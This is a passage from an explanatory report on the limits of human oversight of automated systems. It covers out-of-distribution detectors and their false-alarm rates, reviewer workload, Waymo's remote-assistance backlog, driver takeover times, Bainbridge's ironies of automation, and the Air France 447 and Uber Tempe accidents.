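2. The detector combines some of the classifier's numbers into a single score, S(x), which should be higher for less familiar inputs.
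3. If S(x) is at least λ, the threshold, the detector flags the input, and a person can review it. Otherwise the classifier's answer stands.

Developers often set the threshold λ so that 95% of familiar inputs fall below it. They can do this without examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps because they can't know what those will look like. But the detector will then flag about 5% of familiar inputs even when nothing has changed.

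The simplest score uses the highest class probability. If f_c(x) is the raw score for category c, the classifier's probability for that category is

p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

and the detector's score is S(x) = 1 − max p(c | x), taking the maximum over all categories. This assumes that the classifier is less sure of itself on unfamiliar inputs. The static-like pictures that networks labelled with more than 99.6% confidence show how badly the assumption can fail.

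The energy score uses the raw scores before the classifier converts them to probabilities:

E(x) = −T × log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x) / T),

where T is an adjustable constant, usually 1. Suppose that one input gets raw scores of 10, 5 and 5 for three categories, and another gets 5, 0 and 0. The highest probability is 98.7% in both cases, because only the differences between raw scores affect it. The energies are about −10 and −5, so the second input counts as less familiar. The assumption here is that familiar inputs produce larger raw scores overall.

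The Mahalanobis distance uses the features, h(x), instead. Let μ_c be the average features of the training examples in category c, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest category:

M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest category average. An input 6 units from that average scores 9 if the standard deviation is 2, but 1 if the standard deviation is 6. The method assumes that each category's training examples form a roughly bell-shaped cloud and that unfamiliar inputs land outside all the clouds. If the network discards whatever makes an input unusual, it may place that input in the middle of a cloud.

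In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter threshold based on a classifier's past mistakes. For each category, they average the output probabilities of all correct predictions and find the wrong prediction closest to this average. Any later prediction at least that far from the average goes to a person. They want every prediction the system accepts to be right, but this means people also have to review correct predictions that are that far from the average. An unfamiliar input could still produce a wrong prediction closer to the average than any earlier mistake.

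### Detecting drift across a batch

Some shifts show up only in the mix of cases. Suppose that 30% of the patients in a model's training data were over 70, but 45% of a hospital's last 200 patients were. No individual patient is unusual. But if the mix had not changed, the share of patients over 70 in a group of 200 would typically vary by only about 3 percentage points, so a 15-point rise is very unlikely to be chance.

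Engineers can't simply count ages in a batch of images, but they can run the classifier on a familiar batch and a new one and compare the two sets of output probabilities. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) explains this method. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two distributions and shows whether chance could plausibly explain it. With about 200 images, the method reliably detected several artificial changes, such as cropping and rotation.

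Ginsberg and colleagues' test, the Detectron, targets shifts that are likely to cause errors. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original on the training data but to disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch. Disagreeing is hard on familiar inputs, because a classifier that fits the training data will tend to give the same answers there. If the new classifiers disagree much more on the new batch than on a familiar one, the training data probably doesn't determine the right answers for the new batch. The test did better than existing methods, particularly with very few inputs, in some cases only ten.

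A batch test can give engineers a reason to withdraw or retrain the model, but it can't help a doctor decide which patient's result to doubt.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, which would be 50% for a detector that guesses.

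These definitions count OOD inputs as the positives, as OpenOOD does. Other researchers count familiar inputs as the positives, so "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" can mean either the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm or the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 18 detectors on networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The "far-OOD" images included plants and plain textures. The "near-OOD" images also came from outside the 1,000 categories, but detectors find them harder to distinguish from images in those categories. The table gives AUROC for two of the networks. Mahalanobis++ is a newer version of the Mahalanobis detector that first rescales every feature vector to the same length.

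| Detector | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 73.5% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 62.4% | 79.0% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0% | 92.7% | 55.4% | 74.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 93.3% | 74.7% | 95.1% |

All four detectors did worse on the near images with both networks. Some of this gap is expected, because Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them. The original Mahalanobis detector was the best of the three basic methods on one network but not much better than guessing on the other, so a developer can't assume a detector will work because it has a good reputation.

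Under the definitions in OpenOOD's software, which Shin and Kim used, their results imply many false alarms. To catch 95% of the far images, Mahalanobis++ had to flag 25% of familiar images with ViT-B/16 and 20% with ResNet-50. To catch 95% of the near images, it had to flag 66% and 69% of familiar images, respectively. Shin and Kim's addition measures how unusual an input is along the features most typical of its predicted category. It raised near-OOD AUROC for every detector and network they tried, but the lowest near-OOD false-alarm rate in their main results was about 61%.

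Stronger classifiers make detection easier, but even they can miss many unfamiliar images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, held the false-alarm rate at 5% and measured how many unfamiliar images slipped through. They used EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested, with the best of 21 detectors for each set of images. Only 1.2% of plant pictures slipped through, but 16.9% and 33.1% did in the two sets that OpenOOD counts as near to the familiar images. They also built a new set from 655 images that ImageNet's makers had put in the wrong category, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray, and 65% of these slipped through. These images are harder than most because they had already got past human checks. But all the figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results.

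Detection is much easier when the unfamiliar categories are known in advance. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave a vision-language model the names of the outside categories that were actually in their new set, it missed 6% of the images. When they instead gave it a list of plausible lookalikes generated by a language model, it missed 51%.

### What a reviewer finds among the flags

A detector can catch nearly all OOD inputs and still produce mostly false alarms, because OOD inputs are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 95% of them along with 20% of the 9,900 familiar inputs. It correctly flags 95 inputs and raises 1,980 false alarms, so only 4.6% of its 2,075 flags are correct.

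If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, t the true-positive rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The 20% false-alarm rate is close to the best far-OOD results in Shin and Kim's tests. Other values, again for 10,000 inputs, give quite different numbers:

| Share OOD | True-positive rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Real flags | Share real |
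|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 20% | 2,075 | 95 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 95% | 65% | 6,530 | 95 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 35% | 5% | 530 | 35 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 95% | 20% | 2,750 | 950 | 34.5% |

The second row is roughly what Shin and Kim's near-OOD results imply, and the third is what Rozumnyi and colleagues' hardest images imply.

The detector in the first row saves reviewers a lot of work, even though 95% of its flags are false alarms. At two minutes per review, checking the 2,075 flagged inputs takes about 69 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. Only 5 OOD inputs remain among the 7,925 that nobody reviews.

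The effect on the reviewer's attention is more worrying. The reviewer sees about 21 false alarms for every real one. If flags arrive in random order, any given 20 flags in a row have a 39% chance of all being false. A reviewer who learns this pattern has a good reason to spend less time on each flag, and may then approve the rare input that needed attention. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar inputs through.

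### Errors that detectors miss

No detector can catch every possible shift. A detector reduces an image to one number, so very different images can get the same score. It also has to accept new inputs that resemble the training data without matching it exactly, or it would flag everything. Some of the inputs it accepts will be unfamiliar in ways the score doesn't measure, and a shift made up only of such inputs would go undetected. Ginsberg and colleagues make a similar point about batch tests that compare simplified summaries of the data, which can miss shifts because different distributions can produce the same summary.

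Detectors that check only inputs also can't find a change in which answer is correct for a given input, as happened with COVID-19 patients in early 2020. Someone has to supply correct answers before a detector can find such a change.

A detector can miss a small shift in the data that still makes the model fail. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested three medical models on data from new sources. They set the Mahalanobis detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

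| Model | New data | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data | New inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Another collection of skin images | 92% | 74% | 10% |
| Lung sounds | Recordings from another stethoscope | 79% | 2% | 46% |
| Parkinson's disease | Healthy people imitating patients' movements | 82% | 27% | 98% |

The lung model was almost always wrong on recordings from the other stethoscope, and the detector failed to flag more than half of them. A reviewer who looked only at flagged recordings would have missed most of the errors.

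Detectors did much better on inputs unrelated to the task. The skin model labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of the faces, though the energy detector flagged none. Park and colleagues used the energy detector without retraining the classifier, although its inventors had found that retraining improved the detector considerably.

Detectors can also flag inputs that the model handles correctly. The skin model was still right on 74% of images from the other collection, so even a detector that perfectly identified those images would have sent reviewers almost three right answers for every wrong one. Similarly, a good classifier should still label a blurry photograph of a dog as a dog. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues required detectors to accept such images and flag only new categories, all current methods had serious difficulty.

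A detector of unfamiliar inputs also misses most errors on familiar ones. Suppose, as before, that the model is right on 95% of familiar inputs and 80% of unfamiliar ones. Among the 10,000 inputs, it makes 495 errors on familiar inputs and 20 on unfamiliar ones. If the detector is, within each group, equally likely to flag inputs the model gets right and wrong, it flags 99 of the errors on familiar inputs and 19 of those on unfamiliar ones. It misses the other 397 errors, more than three quarters of the total. A detector based on the model's own confidence should do better, because a model is more often wrong when it is unsure, but it would still miss confident errors.

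### How people respond to flags

Some researchers would have the software hand flagged cases over to a person entirely. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) proposes sending out-of-distribution cases to people, who "might generalize better" than the algorithm. In this design, either the person or the AI makes each decision, so a wrong recommendation can't influence the person. Handing over a case helps only if the person would decide it better than the AI.

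More often, the person sees the model's answer together with a warning. Park and colleagues turned their detector's output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, scaled so that 95% of familiar inputs would score at least 90. About 200 online participants reviewed skin images, lung recordings and movement data with simulated diagnoses, sometimes with the score and sometimes without. They trusted results with high scores more and were more willing to base a medical decision on them, and the reverse was true for low scores. They also learned fairly well which kinds of input would score highly, especially for images.

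The scenarios were hypothetical, and the scores matched the inputs, so the study doesn't show how people react when a detector is wrong. High scores affected trust more than low scores did. This could make things worse on a shift like the one with the new stethoscope, where a recording that got past the detector would have a score of 90 or more and the model would almost certainly be wrong.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues gave people a far more reliable warning. In each of five rounds, 130 participants had 18 seconds to check a classifier's labels on 15 animal pictures. Five labels were wrong, and all five had a yellow border to show low confidence. One group saw errors on species the classifier had not trained on, such as squirrels, while the other saw errors on cats and dogs, which it had trained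 on.

People whose flags marked unfamiliar animals said they understood better how the classifier worked. They also corrected errors about half a second faster, but they corrected slightly fewer of them, 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent, but acknowledge that such a small difference could be due to chance. Both groups left some errors uncorrected even though every error was flagged. Some participants distrusted the classifier so much that they checked all 15 pictures, and one said this "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

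Everyone in this experiment saw flags, so the results can't show how much the flags helped. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which people performed better and decided faster when a classifier reported low confidence in its likely errors than when it was always confident. That suggests accurate flags are useful, but it doesn't show that people would keep responding to flags if 95% were false alarms, as in the base-rate example.

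### When Waymo's cars asked for help

One event can make thousands of unfamiliar inputs arrive at once, rather than at the steady rate the base-rate example assumes. This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for a "confirmation check" that they are making the safest choice. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The outage also caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. The remote staff had to approve a planned action while the car waited, which is much easier than taking over the driving at speed.

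According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars. Without that ratio, outsiders can't tell whether the cars sent too many requests for help or the company had too few operators to answer them.

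A system that calls in human reviewers can quickly fall behind. Suppose that ten reviewers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total, which is plenty on a normal day. If 1,500 requests arrive in one hour, 900 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last one waits another 90 minutes. Any company that staffs its review team for the average day will have this problem, and its reviewers will be overloaded just when conditions are least familiar.

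Waymo responded mainly by trying to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and started revising the confirmation rules, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. This seems sensible for dark signals, which the cars already had a rule for, but it helps less with a new kind of emergency. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

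In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

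The department's stated reasons cover where the cars went, but not whether they sent remote staff a request for help before entering the closure. If they did, the staff's answer was either wrong or too late. If they sent no request, a larger remote team would have made no difference, because the staff would have had no reason to look.

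## Can a passive supervisor take over in time?

Waymo's cars could wait at a dark junction until somebody answered their request, but a car at motorway speed or an aircraft in flight keeps moving while its overseer works out what is wrong. Human oversight is a safeguard only if the overseer can act in time. How quickly they can act depends partly on what they were doing just before, and a supervisor of reliable automation has usually been doing very little.

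### What automation leaves to the operator

The best-known account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge points out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including abnormal conditions, which are the hardest to handle. Automation also takes away the routine work that kept the operator ready for those conditions.

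Operators lose skill when they only monitor. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. An expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Bainbridge argues that someone taking over a faulty process needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but is likely to have less skill and more to do.

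The operator also loses their current knowledge of the process. People who run a plant by hand gradually build a mental picture of it from readings, predictions and their earlier decisions. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on much less information.

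Experiments on vigilance suggest that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens, so telling supervisors to pay attention doesn't solve this. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

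Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak, and a controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open and then drops, so the operator learns of the leak only when the controller can no longer compensate for it. Bainbridge concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but a model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence shows no obvious sign of failure.

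Her paper is an argument from observation and earlier studies rather than a test, and it doesn't claim that people can never take over. Much depends on how fast the process goes wrong:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If there is less time than that, thoroughly practised responses may buy some.
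- If the failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. Where that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, Bainbridge says nobody should build the process.

An aircraft can't shut down in mid-air, so somebody or something has to stabilise it, as the crew of Air France 447 had to in 2009.

### Why watching is different from doing

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying rules taken from specialists. The researchers varied how much of the decision participants controlled, then made the system fail. They measured how long participants took to decide without it and how well participants understood the situation, which psychologists call situation awareness.

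People with low situation awareness were slower to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers, though they also considered others, including poor vigilance and complacency.

Lecture slides from NASA connect this to the generation effect, in which people remember what they produced themselves better than what they were given. For example, a navigator who chooses each turn has to compare routes, and so already knows the alternatives when one is blocked. Someone who watches a system choose may remember every turn but never have considered the alternatives, and has to start comparing them after the system fails. A supervisor can therefore be fully attentive and still slow, so reminders to look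 at the display would not fully solve the problem.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from research on automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They measured takeover time from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. This includes the time needed to perceive the signal, decide what to do and move the hands and feet into position.

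The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that doesn't include the variation between individual drivers. Drivers tended to vary more in conditions where the average was slower, so the slowest drivers probably fall furthest behind the average in those conditions.

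Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of each condition better:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no other task | +0.29 s |
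| Request to take over, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound or vibration, instead of visual only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no clear effect.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget, which is the time left before the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of what its software can do. They averaged 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent ones. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from a study that gave people a 60-second countdown. With more time, drivers check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first, which is probably sensible. The overall mean therefore doesn't measure how fast people can take over.

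These averages are probably too optimistic for a rare emergency. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and the table shows that practice makes a large difference. Studies also left out drivers who never responded. If 18 of 20 drivers take over after 2.5 seconds and two do nothing, the reported average is 2.5 seconds, even though 10% of the takeovers failed. However, nearly all the experiments used simulators, where drivers may feel less danger and so respond more slowly than they would on a real road.

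A fast takeover can still be unsafe. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time braked or steered quickly but dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues measured only how quickly drivers took over, and they warn that no one can use their results to determine how likely a crash is or how much time is safe.

### How much time drivers need

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review of 100 articles published since 2010, compares takeover times with what happened next. Experimenters had recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Across a set of these experiments, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to start steering or braking, which left another 6 seconds of the recommended budget. Drivers need the remaining time to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre without panic, and it also gives slower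 drivers some margin.

Even these budgets may be too short. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or an even longer one. Those experiments therefore can't show where extra time stops helping. Early testers of the common 7-second budget found that drivers had little awareness of the situation when they took over. However, Liang and colleagues think that outcomes get worse when the budget is much too long, partly because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

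Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers on real roads. That is less than half the average in the meta-analysis, but the drivers may have been company staff who expected to intervene. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary owners would take over.

### When no alarm sounds

In the meta-analysis, 486 of the 520 averages came from conditions in which the car issued a request to take over. In a silent failure there is no request, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

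Passive supervisors are good at taking over in time when the danger is obvious. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), drivers responded quickly to a stop sign (0.87 seconds on average), a pedestrian crossing the road or a braking car ahead. But they often didn't react at all when the automation failed at low speed.

A Swedish research team set up a more dangerous silent failure on a test track. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes two of them, with 76 drivers, in more detail. Each participant supervised a car that seemed to drive itself, at up to 70 km/h behind another vehicle. A safety driver in the back let the researchers simulate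 highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead and leaving the participant roughly three seconds to respond. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

The participants knew that they had to supervise. All had received instructions about the system's limitations, including objects in the lane, and 60 had been through detailed classroom training. They also got reminders if they looked away for too long. Even so, *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) reports that 21 of the 76 crashed (28%), a little less than the "one-third" that Pipkorn and colleagues mention.

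*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a subset of 54 drivers, many of those who crashed were looking at the object they hit. The researchers required 30 of the 76 participants to keep their hands on the wheel, but these drivers crashed about as often as the others and responded no earlier.

The drivers seem to have crashed because they expected the car to act. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected this, and 77% said they realised too late, or not at all, that they had to intervene. A driver who sees an obstacle can't tell whether the car has detected it until the moment when braking should start. Waiting to find out may feel reasonable, but a driver who waits one second out of three has only two left to intervene.

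Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. This is suggestive, but they rated their trust after the event, and a driver who had just failed to react had a reason to say they had trusted the car. The danger was also somewhat artificial, and drivers may worry less about hitting a bag, though the crash rate was similar with the inflatable car.

Pipkorn and colleagues call this event a system limitation because the car was working as designed. They reserve "silent failure" for malfunctions. By that definition, most distribution shifts are also system limitations, since the model works as its developers built it.

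### Nine seconds to a stationary lorry

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry 250 metres away. The time budget is 250 / 27.8, or 9 seconds. Hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so stopping takes another 55 metres once the brakes are on. Use the average of 2.65 seconds from Liang and colleagues for understanding the situation and starting to brake. If the driver takes *n* seconds to notice that the car isn't responding to the lorry, the distance left when braking starts is

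250 − 27.8 × (n + 2.65) metres.

| Time to notice | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s (alarm sounds at once) | 176 m | Stops with 121 m to spare |
| 4 s | 65 m | Stops with 10 m to spare |
| 5 s | 38 m | Hits the lorry at about 57 km/h |
| 6 s | 10 m | Hits the lorry at about 91 km/h |

The driver has plenty of time to take over if the alarm sounds immediately. Without the alarm, noticing the problem one second later can lead to a serious crash instead of a safe stop.

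Takeover can also take longer than the 2.65-second average. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers in dense traffic took an average of 3.52 seconds. A driver who noticed the problem after 4 seconds and then took that long to take over would hit the lorry at about 50 km/h. The 2.65-second average may also be too short for a silent failure, because the drivers had just received a request to take over and did not have to work out whether the car needed them.

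Noticing and acting in time are separate factors in the catch-rate formula, but here they depend closely on each other. A driver who takes 5 seconds to notice no longer has enough time to act.

### Designs that keep people ready

The most direct remedy is to leave people some of the work. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task with different levels of automation. While the automation worked, people performed best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Letting automation choose the action lowered people's workload and improved their awareness, but improved their performance only slightly.

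Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found something similar with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group had an aid that diagnosed faults, another had an aid that also recommended repairs, and a third had an aid that made the whole repair once the student approved its diagnosis and plan. Only the third group had trouble returning to manual control when the aid failed. These students were "in the loop" because the aid made no repairs without their approval, but approving repairs did not keep them ready to make repairs themselves.

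Doing the work by hand did not make people check more carefully, since automation bias appeared with all three aids. Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that points the other way. People recovered better after using a system that acted by itself unless they vetoed it, and they had apparently spent more time checking its diagnoses. That result is hard to interpret because the time limit for a veto put this group under different time pressure, and practice also had a strong effect. Still, it suggests that the benefit comes from what people do while supervising, which a job description may not reveal.

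It is also unclear how to apply these findings to an AI system that reads scans or screens loan applications, because there may be no physical action to leave to a person. The closest equivalent is probably to have the overseer make some judgments before seeing the system's answers.

Better takeover requests can also help. Drivers respond faster to sound or vibration than to a light, and Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors so that the car can request a takeover earlier. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. Sensors in the wheel and pedals already help to predict this, but researchers are still testing cameras that track attention and wearable devices that estimate mental state. All of these measures depend on the car detecting the problem, so they don't help when it fails silently.

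Tivesten and colleagues linked three kinds of driver behaviour before the test-track event to a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at the middle of it, and responding slowly to reminders. A car could watch for these during an uneventful drive and return control to the driver before anything went wrong. The patterns come from only 54 people in one scenario, so they may not predict crashes as well elsewhere.

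Unaided practice may remedy fading expertise, and it should also help operators take over. According to NASA's slides, operators respond particularly poorly to the first failure because they do not expect it at all. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or time in a simulator where that is impractical. Operators may want the practice. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. Deliberately making the automation fail more often would also provide practice, but she warned that people would then stop trusting it.

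Bainbridge recommended preparing operators for faults that nobody can rehearse by teaching them general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. This takes longer than teaching a checklist and is hardest to justify for a system that rarely fails. She thought such systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get almost no practice on the job.

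## Air France 447, the Uber crash in Tempe and what accident records omit

Experimenters choose when the automation fails and know the right response in advance. Accident investigators must work backwards from recordings, but the people they study had far more at stake and weren't expecting a test. Air France flight 447 and the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, are two of the best-documented cases in which people failed to prevent an accident when automation failed. The Air France pilots knew at once that they had to take over but misjudged the situation, while the safety driver in Tempe was not looking at the road and missed a danger that would have been easy to recognise.

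### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The autopilot was flying the aircraft, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. A few minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, reconstructs the rest of the flight:

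| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and an alarm sounds. One co-pilot takes manual control and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds". He soon notices that they are climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again after 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins. The co-pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up further. |
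| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

A wing stalls when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Normally the A330's computers limit the angle whatever the pilot does with the stick. When the speed readings stopped agreeing, the computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The co-pilot who wasn't flying read this change aloud, but the BEA thinks the co-pilot who was flying may not have taken it in and may still have believed the aircraft could not stall.

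The cockpit displays made the problem harder to diagnose. The flight-control computers were designed to detect blocked probes, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. No message warned of unreliable airspeed readings. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the co-pilot fear that they were going too fast. He later said, "I have the impression we have speed". The flight director, a pair of bars that show pilots where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars were directing the nose slightly up.

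The stall warning then became misleading. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning, while raising it could silence the warning. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently reacted to the warning by pulling up.

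Both pilots called out the loss of airspeed within seconds of the alarm, and they had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. They noticed the problem, but the assumption that an overseer will judge an unfamiliar case well did not hold. In the BEA's simulation of the flight without the co-pilot's stick inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and height changed little over the first 49 seconds, the period for which the simulation was valid. Someone had to correct the roll, but the co-pilot's large nose-up inputs were worse than doing nothing.

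The pilots' training had not prepared them well for this. All three had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but they knew the failure was coming, and the exercise did not produce the stream of messages seen on flight 447. The co-pilots had practised approaching a stall only at about 10,000 feet, and again they expected the warning. At cruising height, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. Air France had told its pilots about earlier incidents with blocked probes, but the BEA concluded that this was not enough to make crews plan for them.

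The captain had also left the cockpit without clearly putting either co-pilot in charge. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced co-pilot, who was flying, but the other gradually took the lead after the autopilot disconnected. Air France's training did not systematically prepare co-pilots to stand in for a captain.

### Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for tests of its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline, counted back from the impact:

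| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", which it expects to stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
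| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", now in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes over | Starts to steer |

The software used an object's past positions and the usual behavior of its class to predict where it would go. But it discarded the past positions every time it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking across the road, yet the software treated her as a series of new objects that were either stationary or travelling along the next lane. Its design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

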